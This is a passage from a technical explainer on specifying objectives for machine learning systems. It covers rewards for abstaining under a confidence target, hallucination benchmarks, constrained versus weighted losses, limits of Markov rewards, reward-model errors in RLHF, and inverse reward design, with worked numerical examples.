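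He and colleagues left out the division, but the penalty then grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, and the strictest targets dominate training. To counter this, they multiplied all the rewards for a given target by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling affects how well training works without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With $b$ fixed at 0, the abstention rate swung sharply, and with $b$ fixed at 1, the model did not learn to tell the targets apart.

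Two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, were trained, and both were tested on eight sets of questions. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the smaller model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as the target rose.

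An accuracy of 81% still falls short of a 90% target, and the shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the larger model missed its targets by 37 percentage points on average, no better than the same model trained on binary rewards, although it did abstain more. With a right answer scored as $1-t$ and a mistake as $-t$, its average score improved from −0.31 to −0.13, but a model that always abstained would have scored 0. He and colleagues attribute the difficulty to missing knowledge, which leaves few answerable questions to pick out. But a model that could detect gaps in its knowledge would abstain, so the training seems not to have taught it to detect them reliably.

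Other designs use rewards closer to those for scoring forecasts. In one that He and colleagues used for comparison, the model reports a confidence with each answer, and a separate rule discards answers whose confidence is below the target. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained this way missed its targets by more on average than the one trained with He and colleagues' method, but had a better overall score. At 30 billion parameters, their method was better on both measures. *CalibraRL* (2026), which is for models that look up documents, gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty based on the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the reward for abstaining is higher on questions that an earlier version of the model usually got wrong.

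### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to calibrated models. They stress that a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. For example, a program that uses a table of known answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue instead in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. They list all possible models and questions, then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on.

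The two positions conflict less than they appear to because they define errors differently. In Mohsin and colleagues' construction, even a model that outputs "I don't know" counts as hallucinating, because the correct answer is always something else. Their argument about undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case, allows only the answers 0 and 1, so a model can't abstain. The construction also defines the correct answers to differ from the models' outputs, so it gives no estimate of how often a model will be wrong about real birthdays.

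One of their proofs also has a mistake. To show that every model fails on infinitely many questions, they assign question $k$ to model number $k \bmod (k+1)$. That number is always $k$, so each model gets only one question. An assignment that gives each model infinitely many questions would repair the proof.

A more practical objection is that users rarely state a confidence target. Kalai and colleagues accept this and say that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out hedged answers, and a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Web search can supply some of the facts a model lacks, but binary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

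### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience is a test from the firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the rule for $t=0.5$. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the test launched, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

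The test also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. A rate of 50% means that half of those responses were wrong answers and the rest were abstentions or partial answers.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. On the version of the test introduced in October 2026, two Google models have the lowest rate, 4%: Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, where effort is a setting for how much computing the model does per question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest main score, 67. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of all questions it gets wrong, about 12%, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second on accuracy, according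 to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The rate can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures are not directly comparable with the current ones because the October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.

A low rate is not evidence of knowledge, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

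Combining the two measures can create a new misspecification. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's general index and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. If it learns the answer to one of those 9 and gets it right, its accuracy rises by 1 point, which adds 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, or by about 2.9 points, which subtracts 0.14. Its index score therefore falls by about 0.04, even though it made no new mistakes.

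## Combining several aims in one objective

The Artificial Analysis index adds up accuracy and the avoidance of hallucination with fixed weights, and designers usually combine losses in the same way. They train the network on a weighted sum such as

$$L=w_1L_1+w_2L_2$$

where the designer picks $w_1$ and $w_2$, which are separate from the weights inside the network. Their ratio is an exchange rate. If $w_1$ is 1 and $w_2$ is 5, a change that lowers $L_2$ by 1 is worth making as long as it raises $L_1$ by less than 5. The driving reward that tolerated one collision per 100 km contained an exchange rate of this kind.

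The rate depends on the units. If a designer measures $L_2$ in centimetres instead of metres, its values become 100 times larger, and $w_2$ must be 100 times smaller to keep the same rate. Giving both losses a weight of 1 is therefore not neutral.

### A trade-off that no weights select

Suppose a team is building a network for a phone, with one loss that measures its errors and another that measures its battery use. The team can build only three versions, with losses of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). No version beats another on both losses, so all three lie on the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. The table shows the weighted sums of the losses when the two weights add up to 1.

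| Weight on errors | (0, 10) | (6, 6) | (10, 0) | Lowest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | (10, 0) |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Tie between the extremes |
| 0.7 | 3 | 6 | 7 | (0, 10) |

The middle version always scores 6, and one of the extremes always scores 5 or less, so no weights select (6, 6). But (6, 6) is the right choice for a team that wants as few errors as possible with a battery loss of at most 7, because the version at (0, 10) uses too much battery and the one at (10, 0) makes more errors.

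The straight line between the two extremes passes through (5, 5), and (6, 6) lies above it, so no weight makes that version the best. A version at (4, 4) would have the lowest weighted loss for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. If the team installed each extreme version on half the phones, the average losses would be 5 and 5, better than (6, 6) on both counts. A team that cares only about the average over all phones should do that. But half the users would then have a phone whose battery soon runs flat, and the other half would have one that makes many errors.

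*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for constraints over fixed weights and gives an example with a continuous range of choices. The aim is to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The possible pairs of losses form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the limit is 0.6, the best allowed pair is (0.8, 0.6). But for any weight $c$, the sum $\cos x+c\sin x$ is lowest at one end of the curve. With $c$ below 1, the solution is (0, 1), which breaks the limit, and with $c$ above 1, it is (1, 0), which is much further inside the limit than necessary.

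If both losses are convex in the network's parameters and some parameter setting keeps the limited loss strictly below its limit, then some weight makes the best allowed solution a minimum of the weighted sum. Neural network losses are rarely convex, however, and a designer cannot easily check the trade-off curve for a dent, because finding the curve near the limit requires solving the problem with the limit in place.

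### Training with a limit

Constrained training minimises one loss while keeping others within limits. To minimise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)\le\epsilon$, where $x$ stands for everything the training can adjust, write the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal L(x,\lambda)=f(x)+\lambda\,\big(g(x)-\epsilon\big)$$

The number $\lambda$, called the multiplier, acts as the weight on the limited loss. Instead of fixing it in advance, the training program changes it as it goes:

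1. Start with $\lambda=0$.
2. Adjust $x$ to lower $\mathcal L$ at the current $\lambda$.
3. Measure how far $g(x)$ is above or below the limit.
4. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(g(x)-\epsilon)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and return to step 2.

The multiplier rises for as long as the solution breaks the limit, and falls when there is room to spare.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has one adjustable number, its speed $x$. Its loss is $(x-3)^2$, which is lowest at 3 metres per second, but local rules limit the speed to 1. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is lowest at $x=3-\lambda/2$. With $\eta=1$, the run goes as follows.

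| Round | Multiplier | Speed | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The excess halves each time, so the speed approaches 1 and the multiplier approaches 4. The final multiplier, which is found during training, is the rate at which the loss would fall as the speed limit rises. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 would lower the loss from 4 to 3.61, or by about 4 per unit of speed. A fixed weight of 4 would have given the same answer, but the designer could not have known that beforehand, and a guess of 3 would have produced a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second.

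With a neural network, finding the best $x$ in every round would take too long, so the program usually takes one gradient step on the network and then one on the multiplier. In two tests by Ramirez and colleagues, this added about 5% and 2% to training time.

### The case for limits over fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues object to using fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements for three reasons. Fixed weights can miss the best allowed solution, as they do on the quarter circle. Finding good weights takes a lot of time and compute. Weighting a requirement also lets training violate it in exchange for improvement on other aims.

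Researchers showed how many training runs it can take to find a suitable penalty weight by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits using at most 50% of its connections. A weight of 0.001 on the number of connections left 84.5% in use, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly halved the range between these weights on a logarithmic scale. After five more full training runs, a weight of 0.221 left 50.5% in use, which they accepted as close enough. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run.

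All seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly, including the one with a quarter of its connections, so the paper's figures do not show that overshooting the limit hurt performance in this experiment, as it claims. The example is evidence only of wasted training runs.

Accuracy did fall in a second experiment. The task was to separate 400 points into two classes while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70% or more. The researchers tried 20 values as fixed weights, then the same 20 as step sizes for the multiplier.

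| Method | Values that reached the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0 of 20 | 74% for the closest, which overshot to 75% |
| Multiplier | 15 of 20 | 84% |

The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two neighbouring grid values, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that works. The result therefore supports the claim that adjusting a multiplier is more convenient than searching for a fixed weight, since many step sizes lead to the right answer but at most a narrow range of weights does.

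Their argument about requirements is less technical. If a company wants a language model to give no unsafe answers but trains it with a fixed weight on safety, the model may still give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful. Lowering the weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising the permitted number of unsafe answers from zero to five is clearly a lower standard. This is a good reason to state a limit and test the network against it, but a weaker reason to prefer one training method over another, because a team can publish a limit and still use a fixed weight to meet it.

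### Where limits cause trouble

When a quantity has no natural limit, a weight describes people's preferences better than a threshold. A car's passengers prefer a smoother ride, for example, but no particular amount of shaking makes a trip unacceptable. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend constraints only for real requirements. They also advise designers to enforce a requirement directly where the problem allows it. For instance, the delivery robot could have a speed governor.

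A set of limits may also be impossible to satisfy. If the robot must go no faster than 1 metre per second and no slower than 2, every speed breaks at least one rule. With $\eta=1$, the two multipliers together rise by at least 1 in each round and never settle. A multiplier that keeps growing is a useful warning, but the training run does not determine which rule to relax.

Training can be unstable even when a solution exists. With a step size of 4 instead of 1, the robot's multiplier jumps back and forth between 0 and 8 forever, while the speed alternates between 3 metres per second forwards and 1 backwards. On the quarter circle, a smaller step is not enough, because the Lagrangian has no minimum at the right answer. The plain method therefore either circles around that answer or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer at every limit they tried by making the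 multiplier respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated total, which adds another setting to tune.

A network can meet a limit on the training data but break it on new data. This is a form of estimation error, and it also occurs when the aims are combined using fixed weights.

### Limits met only on average

In reinforcement learning, a limit usually applies to an average over time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which a robot guards a hallway with a gate at each end. From the hallway it must move to one of the gates, and from a gate it can either stay or return to the hallway. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each gate and as much of the rest as possible in the hallway.

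Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step in the hallway and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for each step at a gate. If both gate rewards are below 1, it earns the most by returning to the hallway every second step. It then splits the other half of its time between the gates, so it spends a quarter of its time or less at one or both of them. If the higher gate reward is above 1, the robot earns the most by staying at a gate forever. The correct behaviour is among the best only when both gate rewards are exactly 1, and in that case all behaviours earn the same.

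Unlike in the example of the three phone networks, suitable weights always exist here, because a robot can mix behaviours over time, which fills in any dents in the trade-off curve. But those weights may leave the right behaviour tied with many wrong ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy has the same expected result, but only picking at random is safe if the opponent can change strategy.

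The robot can solve the task by tossing a coin between its two options at every step, which gives each place a third of its time. The same essay warns that random choices make accountability harder. A company may struggle to explain why what a customer saw or what a car did was chosen at random. But if randomness is ruled out and the action can depend only on the current state, working out whether any policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems.

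Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, and keep updating the multipliers while the robot works. Each multiplier measures how far the robot has fallen behind at one gate. When the shortfall grows large enough, the robot goes there and stays until it has caught up. They prove that the long-run averages meet the limits. In a larger simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 test runs met the limits.

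At any given moment, though, the robot follows a policy that would break the limits if it continued, and a gate may be unattended for a long time. That may be acceptable for a patrol but not for a speed limit. A delivery robot that travels at 3 metres per second for a third of the time and stands still for the rest averages 1 metre per second. If a limit must hold at every moment, the designer has to apply it to each moment rather than to the average.

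### A goal that no reward expresses

Adding constraints is one way to depart from standard reinforcement learning, in which a program maximises the expected sum of a single reward. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that this standard form can express everything we mean by goals and purposes, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what the reward can be based on. The reward is usually Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action.

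A Markov reward cannot express some rankings of policies. For example, a hospital robot works in two corridors and passes people on the left or the right. Its choice of side does not affect which corridor it enters next. The staff do not mind which side it uses as long as it is always the same one, so they want "always left" and "always right" to rank above both policies that use a different side in each corridor.

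Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the expected number of steps the robot spends in each corridor, with later steps discounted. These are the same for every policy, because the robot's choices do not affect where it goes. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards in the two corridors, a policy that uses side $a$ in the first and side $b$ in the second has the value

$$V(a,b)=d_1r_1(a)+d_2r_2(b)$$

Adding up the values of the two consistent policies gives

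$$V(\text{left},\text{left})+V(\text{right},\text{right})=V(\text{left},\text{right})+V(\text{right},\text{left})$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. If both consistent policies scored higher than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward gives the ranking the staff want.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the reverse of this case, in which the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. They give a similar example on a grid, where the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is. They also provide an algorithm for small, fully known environments that writes the task as a set of linear inequalities on the rewards, then either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In nearly every setting they tested, some randomly chosen tasks had no suitable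 reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The hospital can avoid the problem by choosing one side for the robot to pass on. A reward of 1 for passing on the left makes "always left" the best policy, and the staff lose nothing they care about. The impossibility matters more when the designer cannot tell in advance which of the acceptable policies the robot will be able to learn.

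### When a single reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The first four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

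| Condition | Meaning | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy, if neither is better and they are not equal |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | A over B, B over C and C over A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one does not change their order | A limit on an average |
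| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, whatever the gain |
| Temporal indifference | A shared first step can shrink the difference between two futures but not reverse it | Passing people on the same side every time |

When all five conditions hold, the value $u$ of a history that begins with the step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

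$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and the discount $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, may differ from step to step. The hospital robot breaks the last condition because a first pass on the left makes another left pass better, while a first pass on the right makes it worse.

A limit on an average can break independence, because mixing the same third option into two choices can reverse the preference between them. For example, a factory may emit at most 1 unit of pollution a day on average. Process A earns 1 and emits 1, process B earns 2 and emits 2, and closing for the day earns and emits nothing. The owner prefers A to B, since B breaks the limit. But tossing a coin each day between B and closing earns 1 and emits 1 on average, which is allowed, while tossing a coin between A and closing earns only 0.5 on average, so the owner prefers the mixture with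 B.

One response is that a goal like this is irrational, and another is that independence is too strict. The designer can also use the example as a practical test by asking whether the people affected would accept the coin toss. People who live near the factory and worry about each day's pollution would object, which suggests that they did not want a limit on the average. If the people affected accept the coin toss, the goal is coherent enough to pursue, but it needs a constraint.

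The indifference points used to test driving rewards assume continuity. Someone who puts safety strictly first violates this assumption, because they would accept no risk of a crash for any number of successful trips, and so would never let the car drive. Most people who say safety comes first probably mean that it should have a very large but finite weight, which a single reward can express. Incomparable goals are a more serious problem for a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes such goals from the start, and suggests that designers stay open to other ways of describing goals.

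### Priorities, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three families of goals that designers often have, the first of which involves several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's result rules out the following rankings, except in special cases where only one of the rewards makes any difference.

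| Goal | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first reward, using the second only to break ties |
| Best worst case | By the lowest of the expected totals |
| Meeting targets | By the number of rewards that reach their targets |
| Constraint | By the second reward, among policies that keep the first above a limit |

A Markov reward also cannot express aversion to risk in general. Many people would rather have 5 points for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference by maximising the average of a function that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root. The root of 5 is about 2.24, while the gamble gives an average root of 1.66. Replacing each reward with its square root does not have the same effect, because four rewards of 1 have the same total as one reward of 4, but their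 roots add up to 4 instead of 2. Skalse and Abate prove that no other replacement works across all possible sequences of events, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is.

The third family concerns what the program could do rather than what it does. For example, "Always be able to return to the start" does not require the robot to actually go back. In a building the designer knows well, a reward could penalise each place the robot cannot return from. Those places would be different in another building, so the designer would have to write a new reward. Such instructions are useful when a robot trains in a simulator, because staying well away from danger leaves room for errors in the simulation.

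All these results require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be the best, and that policy always takes the same action in a given state, there is always a Markov reward that makes it the best. Skalse and Abate consider this standard too weak, because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. A designer who already knew the best policy would also have little need for training.

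### What memory recovers

Many of these goals become achievable if the program can remember more. If the hospital robot's state includes the side it used last, a reward of 1 for using the same side again ranks both consistent policies above the mixed ones. Memory also helps with risk, because the program can consider the reward it has already received when it decides whether to gamble.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example with two rewards that can stand for food deliveries to two villages. A lorry brings 4 tonnes to one village at random, and the program then chooses which village gets a second lorry with another 4 tonnes. The score is the amount the worse-off village receives. A program that stores where the first lorry went sends the second to the other village and always scores 4.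 Without that record, it sends the second lorry to the same village half the time and scores 0, so its average score is 2.

The result depends on whether the program scores each round separately or scores each village's average amount over many rounds. If it chooses the second village at random, each village receives 4 tonnes on average, so the score based on averages would be 4 even without memory. As with the limits on the guard robot, the designer has to decide whether fairness must hold in every round or only in the long run.

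Designers can overlook a drawback of this kind of memory. An ordinary policy no longer needs its reward after training, but if a policy depends on past rewards, the robot must keep measuring them in use. A laboratory may judge a robot's work during training with motion-capture sensors and thermal cameras that customers don't have at home. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method also requires continued measurement, because the guard robot must keep tracking its time at each gate.

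Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards. In the villages example, the best prediction for the first lorry is 2 tonnes to each village, which doesn't help with the second. If another available plan reliably delivers 3 tonnes to each village, that plan is the better choice under predicted rewards, because it scores 3 instead of 2. With the true rewards, the original plan would be better because it would score 4. If the program will have to rely on predicted rewards later, it should therefore train with them from the beginning.

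Memory does not help with every goal. A program's record of everything it has done does not show whether it could return to the start, and no memory makes justice and mercy comparable. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing objectives, including reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, and temporal logic, which states rules such as "eventually reach the exit". Several of them can each express a task that the others cannot. A few methods can express everything that the less expressive ones can, but the researchers suspect that these are too hard to optimise in general, so a designer has to choose a method that fits the goal and can still be optimised.

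## Getting the objective from people or from language models

Most of the methods so far require the designer to write the objective as a formula, but many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. A doctor can often pick the better of two replies to a patient without being able to list everything that makes it better. Designers have therefore looked for ways to build the objective from people's judgements, or to have a language model write it.

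### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and a network learns a reward from their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that every output has an unknown reward $r$ and that people choose A over B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

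Suppose doctors choose reply A over reply B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, which gives a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.10. If they choose B over C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. With C's reward set to 0, B's is 1.39 and A's is 2.48. The model then predicts that doctors would choose A over C with odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

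Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the usual steps for a language model:

1. Pretrain the language model on text.
2. Generate several replies to each prompt and ask people to rank them. A ranking of four replies gives six pairs.
3. Train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred reply in each pair a higher reward. The loss is the log loss on people's choices, which is the logistic loss with the difference in reward as the margin.
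4. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce replies that earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour.

The same approach works for driving. People compare two whole drives, and the formula uses each drive's total reward.

### Errors in the reward model

A reward model is a trained network, so it has its own approximation and estimation errors. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a single number. If the doctors chose A over C only 70% of the time, no three rewards would match all three percentages. This mismatch is approximation error, which more comparisons would not reduce. Approximation error also arises when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or when the network cannot represent the reward that best explains their choices.

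Estimation error is most dangerous for replies that people rarely compare. Suppose reply D appears in one comparison out of 1,000 and happens to win. The loss on that comparison keeps falling as D's reward rises, so the best fit gives D the highest reward the network allows. The reward model then fits the comparisons very well, but a language model trained to maximise the reward will produce D every time.

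Zhu and colleagues analyse this problem for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The error in the fitted reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons, but only for differences that the comparisons cover. They construct a case with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. A pessimistic method, which judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, has a shortfall that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in the same case, because it gives lower scores to actions that rarely appear in the data. A designer can't apply this method directly to a neural network, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour has a similar effect.

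That penalty does not remove the problem, though. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, the ideal policy $\pi$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply $x$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Suppose one in every 1,000 of its replies recommends a dangerous dose in a confident tone. The true reward for such a reply is −1, but the reward model gives it 5. The reward model correctly gives every other reply 0. Its mean squared error on the starting model's replies is 36/1,000, or 0.036, which looks small. With $\tau=0.5$, the factor for the dangerous replies is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so they make up about 96% of the new policy's output.

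Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, make the general point that a small prediction error on the starting model's outputs does not guarantee a good policy, because the exponential factor can amplify modest errors where the predicted reward is high. They therefore judge a reward model by the true reward of the resulting policy. Their proofs cover a simplified case in which the reward depends on one hidden direction in the inputs.

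One remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model every few policy updates, giving more weight to comparisons of replies that the current policy is likely to produce. This method did significantly better than standard methods at summarising text and at chat. It needs no new comparisons, but the designer must know how likely the starting model was to produce each reply in the data. Reweighting also cannot add information about kinds of reply that nobody compared.

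A reward model can cause optimisation error too, even if it ranks every pair correctly. Suppose the true order of three replies is A, B, C, and the language model starts by producing A half the time, B half the time and C almost never. The first reward model below ranks all three pairs correctly, and the second ranks C above B.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance of the reward at the start |
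|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 1 |

The first model barely distinguishes the two replies that the language model produces, so training receives almost no signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so the minimum time is about 34 times as long for the first model as for the second. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on an imperfect reward model could give better results than training on the true reward if the imperfect one separated the likely replies more clearly. A reward model that works well for one language model may also work badly for another, because the two produce different replies. Tests of reward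 models usually report only the share of pairs ranked correctly, which measures neither effect.

The comparisons record which reply doctors prefer, which is only a proxy for which reply helps the patient. Training the reward model better would not remove this misspecification.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward usually has particular situations in mind, and the reward may be wrong in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the goal. In their example, a robot must reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer considers only grass, dirt and the target, but the robot later encounters lava.

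They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote for features such as grass and dirt, and let $w$ be a candidate for the weights that express the real goal. The probability of writing $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[w^\top\phi(\xi)]\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the route that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows the written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along it. The expectation is therefore the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate $w$:

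$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[w^\top\phi(\xi)]\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the written reward. The term $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer might have written. Without it, a candidate that gave every route a high value would look likely whatever the designer wrote. Calculating $Z(w)$ exactly would mean working out the robot's best route under every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one of them, the robot treats the written reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment.

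The training environment contains no lava, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava's weight. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, and each step reduces the reward by 1. It can take two steps and cross one square of lava, or take six steps and go around it.

| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
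| Through the lava | −12 | −2 | 8 | −2 | −12 |
| Around it | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average reward still crosses the lava, because averaging over the candidate rewards is the same as using a single reward with the average weights. The uncertainty affects behaviour only if the robot also avoids risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which takes it around the lava.

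*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example for a method that learns rewards from demonstrations. The reward is known for every square on a grid except one. On average, moving towards that square is worth 8.0 and going around it is worth 5.2, so the program takes the direct route. If the program subtracts two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the value of the direct route falls to 2.7 and the program goes around.

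In simulations, inverse reward design greatly reduced how often robots entered lava, even when the designer had no label for lava and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square. It also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting ones later. The written reward used only one sensor, but a reward using the other would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot cautiously headed for a target that showed up on both. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as a target before the robot could account for its uncertainty about the reward.

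This caution can also make the robot miss rewards. The robot in the table would avoid the unknown square even if it contained gold worth 10. The method assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features, and that the designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern. The simulations did not test the second assumption with real designers.

Later work has concentrated on asking the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer choose between candidate rewards, including ones known to be imperfect. With five candidates and a perfectly rational designer, the original method has five possible outcomes, one for each candidate that could be best. Comparing candidates in pairs can reveal their full order, which has 120 possibilities. The program picks the question it estimates will be most informative. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward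 Design* (2023) explains that the program can also ask the designer to set some of the weights while the others stay fixed.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the program suggest new situations instead. It looks for an environment in which the candidate rewards that still fit the evidence disagree, and the designer then revises the reward to work there. In a simplified driving task, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The current reward tended to fail in the suggested situations, and the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster than without them. The designer needs a simulator or a large collection of situations for the program to choose from, and the program won't reveal a danger missing from that collection.

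### Letting a language model write the reward

Experts who tune a reward by hand often get it wrong, so several research groups now have a language model write it. The model receives a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy on each candidate, evaluates the policies, and keeps the best reward. It then returns the results to the language model, which writes the next set.

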